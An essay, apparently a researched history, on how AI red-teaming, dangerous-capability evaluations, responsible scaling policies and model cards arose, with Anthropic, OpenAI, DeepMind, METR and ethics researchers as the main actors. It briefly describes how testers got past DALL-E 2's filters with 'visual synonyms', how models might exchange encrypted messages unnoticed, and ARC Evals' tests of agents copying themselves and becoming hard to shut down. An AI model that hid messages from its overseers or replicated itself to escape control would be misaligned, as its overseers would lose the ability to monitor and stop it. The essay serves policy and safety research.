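People did not agree well about what counted as a successful attack. Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers rate 1,000 of the attacks again, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between the reviewers and the original attackers was 0.32, and it rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point rating to yes or no.

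Amodei, Clark, Chris Olah and Tom Brown co-wrote the study, so the early safety team at OpenAI had a direct part in it. But when the researchers did not know how to proceed, they interviewed professionals in "trust and safety", the departments that deal with abuse on websites. These professionals taught them how to protect people who read disturbing text all day, for example by warning them first and letting them skip a conversation. Ganguli and colleagues also named Facebook's collection as one of the two studies closest to their own.

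### OpenAI's outside experts

OpenAI recruited red-teamers for their expertise. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) dates the company's use of outside red-teamers to DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022. But OpenAI had done something very similar in 2019, when it asked terrorism researchers and other academics to test GPT-2 before releasing the largest version, though it didn't call this red-teaming. Brundage connects the two efforts, since he worked on OpenAI's policy team and co-wrote its account of DALL-E 2's risks.

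DALL-E 2 had filters to stop people from making sexual images. The testers got past the filters with "visual synonyms", descriptions of innocent things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the filters before releasing the product.

The exercise for GPT-4 was larger. Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, a collection of case studies from an industry body, reports that OpenAI began recruiting in August 2022 and engaged 41 researchers and professionals. Their fields included chemistry, nuclear risk, disinformation, law, education and fairness. An exercise of this kind runs as follows:

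1. The company's staff decide which risks to test, by asking who might harm whom and how.
2. They recruit people who understand those risks.
3. They choose which version of the model to test. A version without safeguards reveals what the model can do, and a nearly finished product reveals whether the safeguards work.
4. They give the testers instructions and a way to use the model. The testers record what they typed, what the model answered and how serious the problem is.
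5. The staff decide whether each answer breaks an existing rule or calls for a new one, and try to fix the faults.
6. They turn the most useful examples into automatic tests for later models.

GPT-4's testers found that it could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as ordinary characters. This led OpenAI to investigate whether GPT-4 could encrypt a message that another model could read. Two models that could do this might exchange information without their users noticing.

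Microsoft tested GPT-4 too, because it wanted to use the model in its Bing search engine. Starting in October 2022, more than 20 of its experts tested the bare model, and more than 50 later tested the Bing chatbot in weekly rounds.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

Dangerous instructions are harder to judge than insults, because few people can tell whether a method for making a nerve agent, for example, would work. Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers asked how to build a bomb or make methamphetamine, and Ganguli and colleagues were not sure they could judge the answers. A model that confidently gives useless instructions may look more dangerous than it is.

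In 2023 Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months working with leading biosecurity experts. They first worked out how someone might use biology to cause harm, which obstacles that person would face, and which tasks would show that a model could help overcome them. The experts then questioned a version of the model at length without the monitoring that public users face. Anthropic reasoned that a single alarming answer proves little, because an attacker would need accurate help with many steps.

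The experts found that the model sometimes gave detailed, accurate, expert-level information, though not often in most of the areas they studied. Larger models did better. Anthropic warned that, without safeguards, models might help people misuse biology within two or three years.

OpenAI had already asked this kind of question in its work on GPT-4, giving priority to natural science, cybersecurity, and whether the model could act on its own or seek power. ARC Evals, part of a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, did some of that testing.

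Dangerous-capability evaluations borrow much of their method from computer security, where specialists routinely start by imagining an attacker and listing what the attacker needs. The choice of questions came largely from outside that field. A security specialist has good reason to ask whether a model can write malicious software, and a biosecurity expert whether it can help make a pathogen, but in 2022 hardly anyone except existential-safety researchers was asking whether a commercial chatbot might try to gain power.

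### Is it for show?

Feffer and colleagues compared six red-teaming exercises: Microsoft's on Bing, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, two by Anthropic, and a public contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention. All six found harmful behaviour, but none led a company to cancel a release. Only three resulted in published examples of what the testers had found. The companies often gave few details of their fixes, so outsiders could not tell whether the fixes had worked.

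By 2023, people expected AI companies to do red-teaming. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey in which 98% of respondents agreed that labs building AGI should commission outside red teams before deploying powerful models. A US executive order that year used the term eight times, but its definition did not specify who should do the testing or which faults to look for. Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting such a vague practice as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", a display of precautions that mainly reassures people.

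They thought the problem was partly that employees may hesitate to recommend stopping a release their company wants, while outside experts can recommend stopping it but have no power to enforce that. When OpenAI opened its network of outside testers in 2023, it told applicants they would work under non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI pays the testers and has published many of their findings, but it chooses which ones to publish.

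The Bing chatbot is an awkward case for defenders of red-teaming. More than 50 experts had tested it with its safeguards on, yet it became notorious for its aggression almost as soon as the public could use it. The testing may still have prevented something worse. Industry accounts can also be careless about results. The Frontier Model Forum's summary of the DeepMind study implies that all 500,000 questions drew offensive replies, when fewer than one in 25 did.

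Defenders can argue that the number of cancelled releases is the wrong measure of red-teaming, because a company can fix the faults it finds and still release the product, as a car maker does when a test reveals weak brakes. The improved filters on DALL-E 2 are one example. Feffer and colleagues themselves acknowledged that red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods had apparently missed. The defenders' argument holds only if the fault can be repaired before release and someone checks the repair.

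Practitioners also say they have little choice but to red-team. Conventional tests use fixed questions, but nobody can list everything people will type into a chatbot. One practitioner told the Data & Society researchers that developers lacked good ways to evaluate generative models and that red-teaming made up for this. That gives companies a reason to red-team, but having done it is hardly grounds for trusting them.

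OpenAI has accepted much of the criticism. Ahmad and colleagues wrote that red-teaming is no cure-all, that its results go out of date as a model changes, and that it needs limits set by outsiders and ways to hold companies responsible for what testers find. Red-teaming can reveal a danger, but companies need a separate rule for how to respond to it.

A different complaint is that AI companies test too little. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that most exercises look for flaws in a single model and neglect how models, users and their surroundings interact. A hospital might use a model that passes every test and still give patients bad advice because its staff trust the model too much. Older military and security red-teaming would have examined the staff as well.

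### Red-teaming in 2025 and 2026

Red-teaming had become routine at large companies by 2025. Google had set up a separate AI red team in 2023, and Nvidia also had one, according to Forbes' *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers To Break AI Models* (2023). In January 2025, Microsoft published lessons from testing 100 generative AI products. The founder of Microsoft's AI red team wrote in SC Media that smaller models were typically safer and that traditional ways of breaking into software still worked best. A company can therefore spend heavily on improving its model's behavior and still lose customers' data through a conventional security flaw in the surrounding software.

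Programs now do more of the attacking. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes a method that addresses the repetition DeepMind saw in its attacks about invisibility. One model lists many things a chatbot should refuse to do, such as explaining how to steal a car. A second model learns to trick the chatbot into doing each of them, and earns extra reward when an attack differs from its earlier ones. OpenAI still uses outside experts, because automated attackers tend to repeat familiar attacks. The experts tested whether its o1 models resisted such tricks, helped plan real-world attacks, and were safe to use in scientific work.

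Models become harder to test as they improve. Ahmad and colleagues expected that testers would need increasing expertise to judge a model's answers. Testing can also be dangerous, because a record of how to get round a safeguard is useful to anyone who wants to do so.

By 2026, AI models were good enough at hacking to serve as red teams themselves. Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview with the companies in Project Glasswing for this purpose. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" had proposed exercises with AI-assisted hacking eight years earlier, when most of the attacks it discussed were still hypothetical. Anthropic restricted the model, which weakens the objection that finding dangers never affects a release.

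### Would companies have done it anyway?

Red-teaming of AI systems would have begun at about the same time without the early safety teams. Microsoft and Facebook were organising it in 2018, using their own security staff or engineers. The US military followed its own tradition. *The Pentagon Is Bolstering Its AI Systems by Hacking Itself* (2021) describes a new unit that would probe machine-learning models for weaknesses before the armed forces used them. Someone at Microsoft may have read Brundage's 2018 report, but the company already attacked all its other products, so it did not need the report to start attacking its AI systems.

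AI companies would also have started searching for offensive output at about the same time anyway. Tay had given them a reason to do so in 2016, and Facebook's researchers paid people to provoke chatbots before DeepMind or Anthropic published anything similar. Facebook's researchers also shared their data, so the openness of Anthropic's study had a precedent. Irving and his colleagues may have led companies to automate these attacks slightly earlier. But the method needed only a good language model and a program that recognises offensive text, and any large AI company would soon have had both.

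It is harder to say where the practice of inviting outside experts to test a model before its release came from. Software companies already paid outsiders to report flaws, but usually in products that were on sale. OpenAI let outsiders study GPT-2 in 2019 because its policy staff wanted practice for more dangerous models. Without those staff, AI companies would probably have taken longer to adopt outside testing, and would have kept relying on their own employees before release and on the public afterwards.

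Without early safety researchers, dangerous-capability evaluations would have come later and in a weaker form. The best evidence against this is that Microsoft, which had no early safety team, asked national-security specialists to examine GPT-4 in late 2022. But Microsoft was testing OpenAI's model, and OpenAI had begun recruiting its own experts two months before Microsoft learned of it. Microsoft may have had the idea independently, but its example can't show that a company with no contact with safety researchers would have run such tests.

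The delay would have varied by danger. Security teams already worked on hacking, so they would have tested models for it as soon as there were signs that models could do it. Tests for help with biological weapons might not have come until a government asked for them or a frightening incident occurred. Tests for power-seeking would have come last, since no customer was asking for them and no chatbot had yet caused a scandal by seeking power.

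## Who wrote the first scaling policies?

A scaling policy is meant to set out in advance what a company will do if tests show that a model is dangerous. Anthropic published the first one on 19 September 2023, and *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison by the policy institute IAPS, treats it as the original example. Several of the people who shaped Anthropic's policy had worked on safety at OpenAI.

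### How a scaling policy works

A company that writes a scaling policy makes five decisions:

1. It names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as helping people build weapons.
2. It sets a threshold, the level at which its present safeguards would no longer be enough.
3. It chooses tests for the ability and decides how often to run them.
4. It lists the safeguards it needs before it goes beyond the threshold.
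5. It states what it will do if a model gets there before the safeguards are ready, which usually means pausing.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, the first general statement of the idea, also asks for accountability. Outsiders should be able to check that the company is keeping its word, and the company shouldn't change its rules hastily or in secret.

Anthropic's rules on biological weapons illustrate how the parts of a scaling policy work together. The company sorts its models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels US laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. In 2023 it treated its models as ASL-2, which required roughly the precautions it was already taking. A model that made catastrophic misuse significantly more likely would need ASL-3 safeguards.

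Anthropic later defined the threshold more precisely as the point at which a model can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The company reasoned that this help would greatly increase the number of people able to do such damage, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much.

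Testing takes time, and a model can improve between tests. Anthropic's first policy therefore required a test each time effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. It also aimed for a sixfold safety margin, so that a model would fail the tests at one-sixth of the effective compute that would make it dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 60 units, for example, the tests would be designed so that it failed at 10. In the worst case, it would pass at 9.9 units and fail the next test at 39.6, still well short of 60. Anthropic also promised to repeat the tests every three months, since people find new ways to get more out of a model after its training ends.

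A model that crosses the threshold needs two kinds of protection. One stops users from getting help with a weapon through Anthropic's own service. The other stops criminals and terrorists from stealing the weights, because a thief could run the model without any restrictions. METR said that a company that can't prevent misuse shouldn't deploy the model, even among its own staff. If the company can't prevent theft, METR said it should secure the weights as well as it can and develop no more models with that ability until its security improves.

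Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) concluded that he and others had been wrong to imagine a single line between safe and dangerous models. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, had also found the tests and thresholds much harder to work out than he expected.

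### Amodei, Christiano and ARC Evals

In a conversation that Anthropic published, a speaker, evidently Dario Amodei, recalled that he and Paul Christiano first discussed the idea of a scaling policy in late 2022. They first considered stopping at a particular point until researchers had solved certain safety problems. But it seemed strange to set a single cap and then remove it, so they moved on to a series of thresholds, each with its own tests and stricter precautions.

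Amodei thought other companies would be less likely to adopt the idea if it came from a competitor, so Christiano set out to design it as a third party. By then Christiano had left OpenAI and ran the Alignment Research Center. Its testing group, ARC Evals, became a separate organisation called METR in December 2023. Beth Barnes, who led the group, had also worked at OpenAI.

Barnes was interested in such tests before the scaling policies existed. According to comments under *Anthropic leadership conversation*, a set of excerpts from the founders' discussion, she and Jade Leung, who worked on governance at OpenAI, were discussing dangerous-capability evaluations in the spring of 2022. A commenter who had been on their team thought the idea was mostly theirs but allowed that it might have come from Anthropic. Another remembered Leung and someone called Jan, probably Jan Leike, proposing it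 that April, and Barnes's group starting in June. By these recollections, OpenAI's safety and policy staff were discussing the idea before ARC Evals existed.

ARC Evals was especially interested in whether an AI agent could acquire money and computers, copy itself, and cope with new obstacles. It called this autonomous replication and adaptation. Someone could use such an agent as a computer worm that tricks people as well as exploits software flaws. In the worst case, an agent with help from even a few people might be impractical to shut down. Anthropic's first policy made autonomous replication a second trigger for ASL-3. Christiano worried that it sounded like science fiction, but he thought it made a good test because it was probably easier for an AI than almost anything catastrophic.

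ARC Evals published its statement of the idea on 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic's policy came out. It credited Christiano with much of the content and design, and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Amodei remembered it differently, saying that Christiano had announced the concept first and Anthropic had followed within a month or two. He may have been thinking of the private discussions, since ARC Evals had already been consulting several organisations, and a British minister and a California state senator had talked publicly about responsible scaling.

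Many people at Anthropic worked on its version. Dario Amodei wrote at least one draft, and a colleague thought it had gone through more drafts than any other document at the company. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, named Dario, who is her brother, along with Christiano, Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, among those who supplied the big ideas. Kaplan and McCandlish had published the scaling laws with Dario at OpenAI. ARC Evals probably also contributed to the details. A commenter on Christiano's defence of the policies said they had helped draft the method for drawing out a model's abilities. Under this method, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least 10% of the time, and testers had to spend about $1,000 on computing for each task. Both rules made it harder to declare a model harmless because testers hadn't tried hard enough to draw out its abilities.

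Karnofsky gave a more tactical account of how the idea arose in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said that AI companies in 2023 were keen to look responsible and make voluntary commitments. He, Christiano and METR's staff looked for a commitment that would do some good and that companies might accept. The two accounts are compatible. Amodei and Christiano had the idea before ChatGPT made AI safety a political topic, and Karnofsky helped persuade companies to adopt it once they had a reason to.

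Christiano was a third party only in a narrow sense. On the day Anthropic published its policy, it announced that he was one of the first five trustees of a body that would eventually choose most of the company's board. Karnofsky had by then married Daniela Amodei, and in *We're Not Ready* (2023) he disclosed the marriage and said it gave him a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Because of these ties, Anthropic and its outside adviser can't count as two independent inventors of the idea, though the ties don't make it a bad idea.

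### How the policies spread

The British government took up the idea within weeks. Before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, it asked leading companies to describe their policies in nine areas, one of which was "responsible capability scaling". *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies* found most of the nine requests reasonable but said the government should also have asked for independent risk assessments. It judged that none of the companies' answers came close to being adequate. Amodei used his speech at the summit to explain Anthropic's policy. *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* begin with the speed of progress. He said that the computing power available for AI was growing eightfold each year, and that systems that could barely finish a sentence a few years earlier were passing medical exams.

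OpenAI told the summit that it was writing a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", a name it preferred because a model's abilities can jump without a large increase in scale. It published this policy as the Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. The framework covered cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and a model's ability to act on its own, and rated each risk low, medium, high or critical. With safeguards in place, every risk had to be medium or lower for OpenAI to release a model, and high or lower for OpenAI to develop it further.

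Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor who had joined OpenAI that year, led the team responsible for the framework. Its main author therefore came from outside the early safety team. But Madry's team wrote it after Anthropic had published its own policy, and OpenAI had already worked with ARC Evals on GPT-4.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. The framework defined "critical capability levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, and said that the wider discussion of responsible capability scaling had informed its approach. The first version was more of a plan than a set of promises, because it listed possible safeguards without tying each threshold to a particular one.

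DeepMind had also worked on the subject before Anthropic published anything. "Model evaluation for extreme risks", a May 2023 paper led by DeepMind researchers, urged companies to test for dangerous abilities and to use the results when deciding whether to train or release a model. Its co-authors included Christiano, Leung, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Shahar Avin, who had helped run the 2017 workshop on the misuse of AI. So the three companies were exchanging ideas through the same small group of people months before any of them had a policy. This makes it hard to credit Anthropic alone or to argue that the three companies arrived at the idea separately.

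Amodei later said that the most prominent AI companies all had such policies within a few months of Anthropic's, and he called this a "race to the top". DeepMind published its policy eight months after Anthropic's, four days before a summit in Seoul where 16 companies promised governments that they would publish similar safety frameworks by February 2025. The signatories included Meta, xAI, Samsung and the Chinese company Zhipu. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

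By March 2025, METR had counted twelve companies with published policies. In "Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies", it found that they typically covered capability thresholds, protection of model weights, limits on deployment, and conditions for stopping. METR had helped design this kind of policy, so its headings unsurprisingly fitted. Still, companies as different as Amazon, Nvidia and the South Korean firm Naver were now following the outline that Christiano's group had proposed eighteen months earlier.

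### The argument over pausing

Anthropic's policy appeared during an argument about whether to stop AI development altogether. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Some existential-safety researchers saw scaling policies as a practical way to get a pause, while others feared that companies would use them to avoid one.

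Supporters argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of what would end it, and that a scaling policy sets out those conditions in writing. LessWrong's essay index *Responsible Scaling Policies* lists one from that October titled "RSPs are pauses done right". METR hoped to win over both people who thought AI was extremely dangerous and people who thought it was too early to worry. If the tests worked, development would stop only where the danger was real. A sceptic who believes no model will ever be able to help make a plague gives up nothing by agreeing to stop if one can.

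Nick Joseph, who worked on training Anthropic's models, made the same point to 80,000 Hours. He added that once a company can't release its next model without certain safeguards, the people building the safeguards come under the same pressure to deliver as the people building the product.

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) defended the policies but conceded much to their critics. He thought an immediate pause would be safest in an ideal world, and that a lasting, worldwide pause that also covered computing hardware manufacturing would reduce the risk more than any scaling policy. But he thought a pause in Western countries alone might move AI development to places with laxer rules, and companies could catch up quickly after a pause using the chips that had accumulated during it. He considered the risk at the time low enough that a company could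 defensibly continue if it had a good plan for noticing when the risk rose.

Christiano's boldest claim was that very good scaling policies could cut the risk from AI about tenfold. One reader found this wild and thought that even a strong international treaty would reduce the chance of catastrophe only from about 60% to 50%, because so much depended on how hard it was to make AI safe. Christiano answered that he was imagining policies backed by international regulation, and that good policies would require a much longer pause if the problem turned out to be extremely hard. Those conditions make his estimate easier to defend, but they also mean it doesn't apply to any policy that companies had published at the time.

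Critics disliked the name most of all. In the dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (Habryka and Greenblatt, 2023), Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that "responsible scaling" assumes that scaling can be responsible and that a company should keep scaling by default. He proposed "conditional pause commitments", under which companies would state when they would stop and when they would resume. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, agreed that this was a better term, although it left out the safeguards. Christiano also had doubts about the name, and thought it reasonable to complain that a private company causing a 1% risk of human extinction is not being responsible.

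The more serious complaint was that Anthropic had not written its rules for ASL-4, the level at which a model might be able to escape or do serious harm by itself. It had promised to write them before reaching ASL-3. Greenblatt called the policy an IOU on the most important questions. He gave Anthropic a 60% chance of filling in the evaluations and some specific safeguards within two years, if it hadn't reached ASL-3 by then. Habryka worried more about what would happen if it didn't fill them in. He said that by the time anyone could tell the promise was empty, so many safety researchers would work for AI companies that few would be free to object.

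Habryka's worry was justified. Anthropic activated ASL-3 after twenty months, and Karnofsky acknowledged in 2026 that the policy still had little detail on ASL-4.

Other critics thought the designers had ignored what older industries knew. simeon_c (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, argued that the policies lacked basic parts of ordinary risk management and let companies promise more than they delivered. Risk managers usually begin by deciding how much risk is acceptable. For example, they might require a dam to have less than a one in 10,000 chance of failing each year, then work out how strong it has to be. Anthropic began with what a model can do and never stated what chance of disaster it would accept. simeon_c wanted companies to build on existing frameworks and to call their documents "voluntary safety commitments". IAPS similarly asked for risk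 thresholds that outsiders could verify.

The criticism is fair, but dam engineers have records of past floods and failures, whereas nobody in 2023 could estimate the yearly chance that a chatbot would help cause a pandemic. A threshold based on ability at least gave testers something to measure, even if the link between the measurement and the danger was a guess.

ARC Evals changed its statement in response to the critics. *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies* preserves the original wording, which called the policies "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing the risk of major catastrophes. On 26 October, a month after publication, the group replaced this with a comparison to "business as usual". It added that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that it did not intend them to replace regulation. It marked the changes and kept a link to the old version, a fuller record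 than OpenAI provided for its founding announcement.

### Did anyone promise to pause?

Karnofsky said in 2025 that a company pausing by itself, whatever its competitors did, "was never the intent", though supporters and critics tended to read the policies as promises to stop. He wanted the policies to embarrass companies into working harder on safeguards and to give regulators something to build on. METR's statement supports him. It suggested that a company might continue scaling if its competitors' scaling posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways of preventing them, including lobbying for regulation. The company would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its actions were no longer safe.

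Anthropic's policy was stricter. The first version said that danger from other companies' models would not make danger from Anthropic's models acceptable, and committed the company to pause if it could not meet its safety standards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. When Karnofsky defended a looser version in February 2026, a commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that Anthropic's employees had almost always described the policy as an explicit commitment and invited people to hold the company to it.

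Karnofsky is probably right about what he and METR intended, since they wrote the exception down at the time. He also conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows how often it has done so. But someone who read the policy literally in 2023 would have expected a pause.

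The policy had effects short of a pause. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's security staff said soon after its adoption that they needed more people to meet the new standard, and they got them. They also limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, which slows the theft of anything as large as a model's weights. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, Anthropic's models would be easier to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring their safeguards, to get help with chemical or biological weapons.

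Many departments had to cooperate to protect against jailbreaks. Researchers built programs to screen conversations, engineers had to run them cheaply inside the product, and other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the programs had blocked. Karnofsky, who advised on this work, was unsure whether the result justified the effort. He also feared that the focus on protecting model weights had drawn attention away from duller kinds of security. He isn't neutral, but these doubts make his account more believable than simple praise would.

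### Would companies have written them anyway?

The idea of tying precautions to levels of danger is much older than AI. A laboratory that studies a deadly virus needs sealed rooms and filtered air, while one that studies harmless bacteria needs little more than a sink and a door. Anthropic borrowed the levels in its scaling policy from this system and compared its tests to those that car and aircraft makers run before selling a product. One of its founders described the policy to US senators as a way of making models safe and hard to steal. The founder recalled that the senators thought this was completely normal and asked whether there were companies that didn't do it.

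Companies also wanted safety commitments they could make publicly. In July 2023, several of them made voluntary commitments at the White House, which included testing whether their models could replicate themselves. With governments about to meet at the British summit, AI companies would have published some kind of safety policy by the end of 2023 even if Christiano had not designed one.

Company lawyers worried about customer lawsuits would probably have written a different kind of policy, since they would have had little reason to restrict a model that had no customers yet. Most product safety rules apply when a company sells something, because a product usually can't harm the public before then. Christiano and his colleagues thought that an AI model could be dangerous before its release, since someone might steal it, or it might escape or speed up the development of still more dangerous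 models, so their rules also covered training and security. Biosafety rules do cover work inside the laboratory, but people would have thought to copy them only if they already believed that a language model, like a virus, could be dangerous there.

No company is known to have reached this kind of policy independently. Anthropic's founders and Christiano had worked together at OpenAI, DeepMind's researchers had written with them, and OpenAI published three months after Anthropic. The companies that signed in Seoul could read the earlier policies. Even the British government's request used a phrase close to ARC Evals' own, so the political pressure on companies came partly from the same people's work.

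The early safety teams deserve some credit for the first scaling policies because the proposal needed a company willing to go first. That company was Anthropic, whose founders had come from OpenAI and had largely got to know each other's work there. A proposal from outsiders might have waited until a government was ready to impose it. The best argument against giving the teams credit is that Christiano and Karnofsky could have written the same proposal without them, from a university or a foundation. Both were worried about advanced AI before OpenAI had a safety team, and Karnofsky never worked there, though he sat on its board.

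Without the early safety teams, scaling policies would have come later and been weaker. Companies would have promised to test their models before release, and might have copied the idea of levels from biosafety or ordinary risk management within a few years. They would have been much less likely to write down a condition under which they would stop training.

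## What came from AI ethics researchers?

A company that tests its models under a scaling policy usually publishes the results in a system card. The format goes back to AI ethics researchers who worked at Google and Microsoft while the early safety teams were forming.

### Ethics teams inside the companies

Margaret Mitchell set up Google's Ethical AI team in 2017, and Timnit Gebru joined in 2018 to lead it with her. Gebru came from Microsoft Research, where Hanna Wallach, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and others studied fairness in machine learning. DeepMind announced its Ethics & Society unit in October 2017, about a year after reporters noticed its first safety hires.

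These teams mostly studied software that was already affecting people, for example in hiring or policing. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, took up the subject after commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The researchers grouped the faces by gender and by skin type, which they rated on a scale from dermatology. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

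An overall accuracy score can hide a gap in error rates between groups. Suppose a company tests a program on 1,000 faces, of which 50 belong to darker-skinned women. If the program gets 17 of those 50 wrong and 8 of the other 950, the company can truthfully advertise that the program is 97.5% accurate.

One of the three programs was Microsoft's, and the first page of Buolamwini and Gebru's paper listed Microsoft Research as Gebru's employer. A year later, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji tested the programs again. Public criticism had led all three companies to reduce their errors on darker-skinned women, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, though this was a fault that engineers knew how to fix.

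### Datasheets and model cards

Buolamwini and Gebru could find these errors only because the products were already on sale. Documentation was a way to catch some of them earlier. In electronics, even the simplest component comes with a sheet that gives its test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed this idea and proposed a datasheet for every dataset.

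A datasheet explains why a dataset's creators made it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, and what people should and shouldn't use it for. Some of the questions it answers are uncomfortable for a company, such as how much the crowdworkers earned and whether the people in the data consented and can withdraw their consent. Gebru and colleagues didn't want software to fill in the answers, because they wanted the creators to think about the questions while they could still change their plans. Much of this work took place at Microsoft.

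*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar document for trained models. All nine authors except Raji worked at Google. A model card would be one or two pages long and have nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats.

Most importantly, Mitchell and colleagues asked developers to report results separately for different groups of people and for combinations of groups. To show why combinations were needed, they cited a failed 1976 lawsuit that accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men, so a Black woman had no chance of a job.

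Mitchell and colleagues also made a concession to companies by writing that a model card need not reveal proprietary training techniques, and that it might not be possible to describe the training data in practice. This made the format easier to adopt but also let a company leave out most of what a datasheet would have covered.

Around the same time, other researchers outside the early safety teams proposed "data statements", "nutrition labels" and "factsheets". If Mitchell's team had never written its paper, companies would probably have used one of these instead.

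Model cards then spread well beyond the large companies. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 of them on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found that adding a card moderately increased downloads, which gave developers a selfish reason to write one. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports more than 2,000 citations each for the papers on model cards and datasheets. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still advises organisations not to register any training dataset without a datasheet.

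### Audits before release

Model cards and datasheets became part of a larger procedure in January 2020. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, described how a company could audit its own AI products before launch. Raji was then a fellow at the Partnership on AI, and the other authors, including Mitchell and Gebru, worked at Google. The audit has five stages:

1. Scoping: the auditors establish what the product is for and whom it might harm.
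2. Mapping: they find out who built each part, interview them, and start listing ways the product could fail.
3. Artifact collection: they gather the documents, including the model card and datasheet, and ask for any that are missing.
4. Testing: they test the product, concentrating on the most serious failures.
5. Reflection: they compare the results with the company's stated principles and recommend what to do.

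Raji and colleagues illustrated the method with two invented products. One was a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. It would work badly for some autistic people and for people whose culture favours a serious face in photographs, even though it sounds harmless. The other product screened families for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead.

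Raji and colleagues wrote that an audit is "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", and that it could lead a company to abandon a product. They wrote this more than three and a half years before Anthropic published the first scaling policy, so existential-safety researchers weren't the only people asking AI companies to consider stopping. Raji and colleagues also borrowed methods from aircraft and medical-device makers, including the kind of risk management that critics later found missing from scaling policies.

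However, these researchers did not set a test result that would require a company to stop. Their auditors were employees who advised managers. Unlike scaling policies, the audit focused on what a product would do to people after launch. Its advantage was that it could address harms nobody had listed beforehand.

### How OpenAI took up the model card

OpenAI borrowed the model card within months. Jeff Wu added usage advice to GPT-2's web page while only the smallest version of the model was public. In a note titled *update readme with usage caveats and calls for research*, he wrote that Mitchell's paper had loosely inspired the advice, and suggested that other projects add similar advice. Wu later helped train InstructGPT.

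By November 2019, OpenAI had published a fuller model card with its findings on GPT-2's biases. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* describes tests for biases involving gender, race, religion and language. GPT-2 tended to associate the word "criminal" with men, for example, and "God" with Christianity. The researchers found no significant difference in gender, racial or religious bias between the two largest versions. They admitted that there was no standard way to test for bias and that all researchers have biases of their own.

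The main text has about two pages on bias and thirteen on misuse and the detection of machine-written text, although an appendix adds ten pages of examples of bias. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* says OpenAI delayed GPT-2 to gain time to test for bias as well as to prepare for misuse. That reading is generous, since OpenAI itself gave the danger of misuse as the reason for the delay, but its staff did treat bias and misuse as part of the same job.

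In September 2020 OpenAI released the 1.3-billion-parameter summarising model it had trained on human feedback, a central project of its safety team. The team's staff used the ethics researchers' format for the accompanying *Model Card* (2020), which credits Mitchell's paper and another that Gebru co-wrote. Few influences on AI companies are so well documented. OpenAI also acknowledged model cards as an inspiration in its system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023.

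### "Stochastic Parrots" and the departures from Google

Three months after OpenAI's model card for the summariser, Google and Gebru parted over a paper about language models, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", which she had written with the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, Mitchell, and others. They argued that large language models use a lot of energy, absorb the prejudices of the internet, and string words together without understanding them, while readers assume there is a meaning behind the text. They recommended, among other things, building datasets no larger than their creators could properly document.

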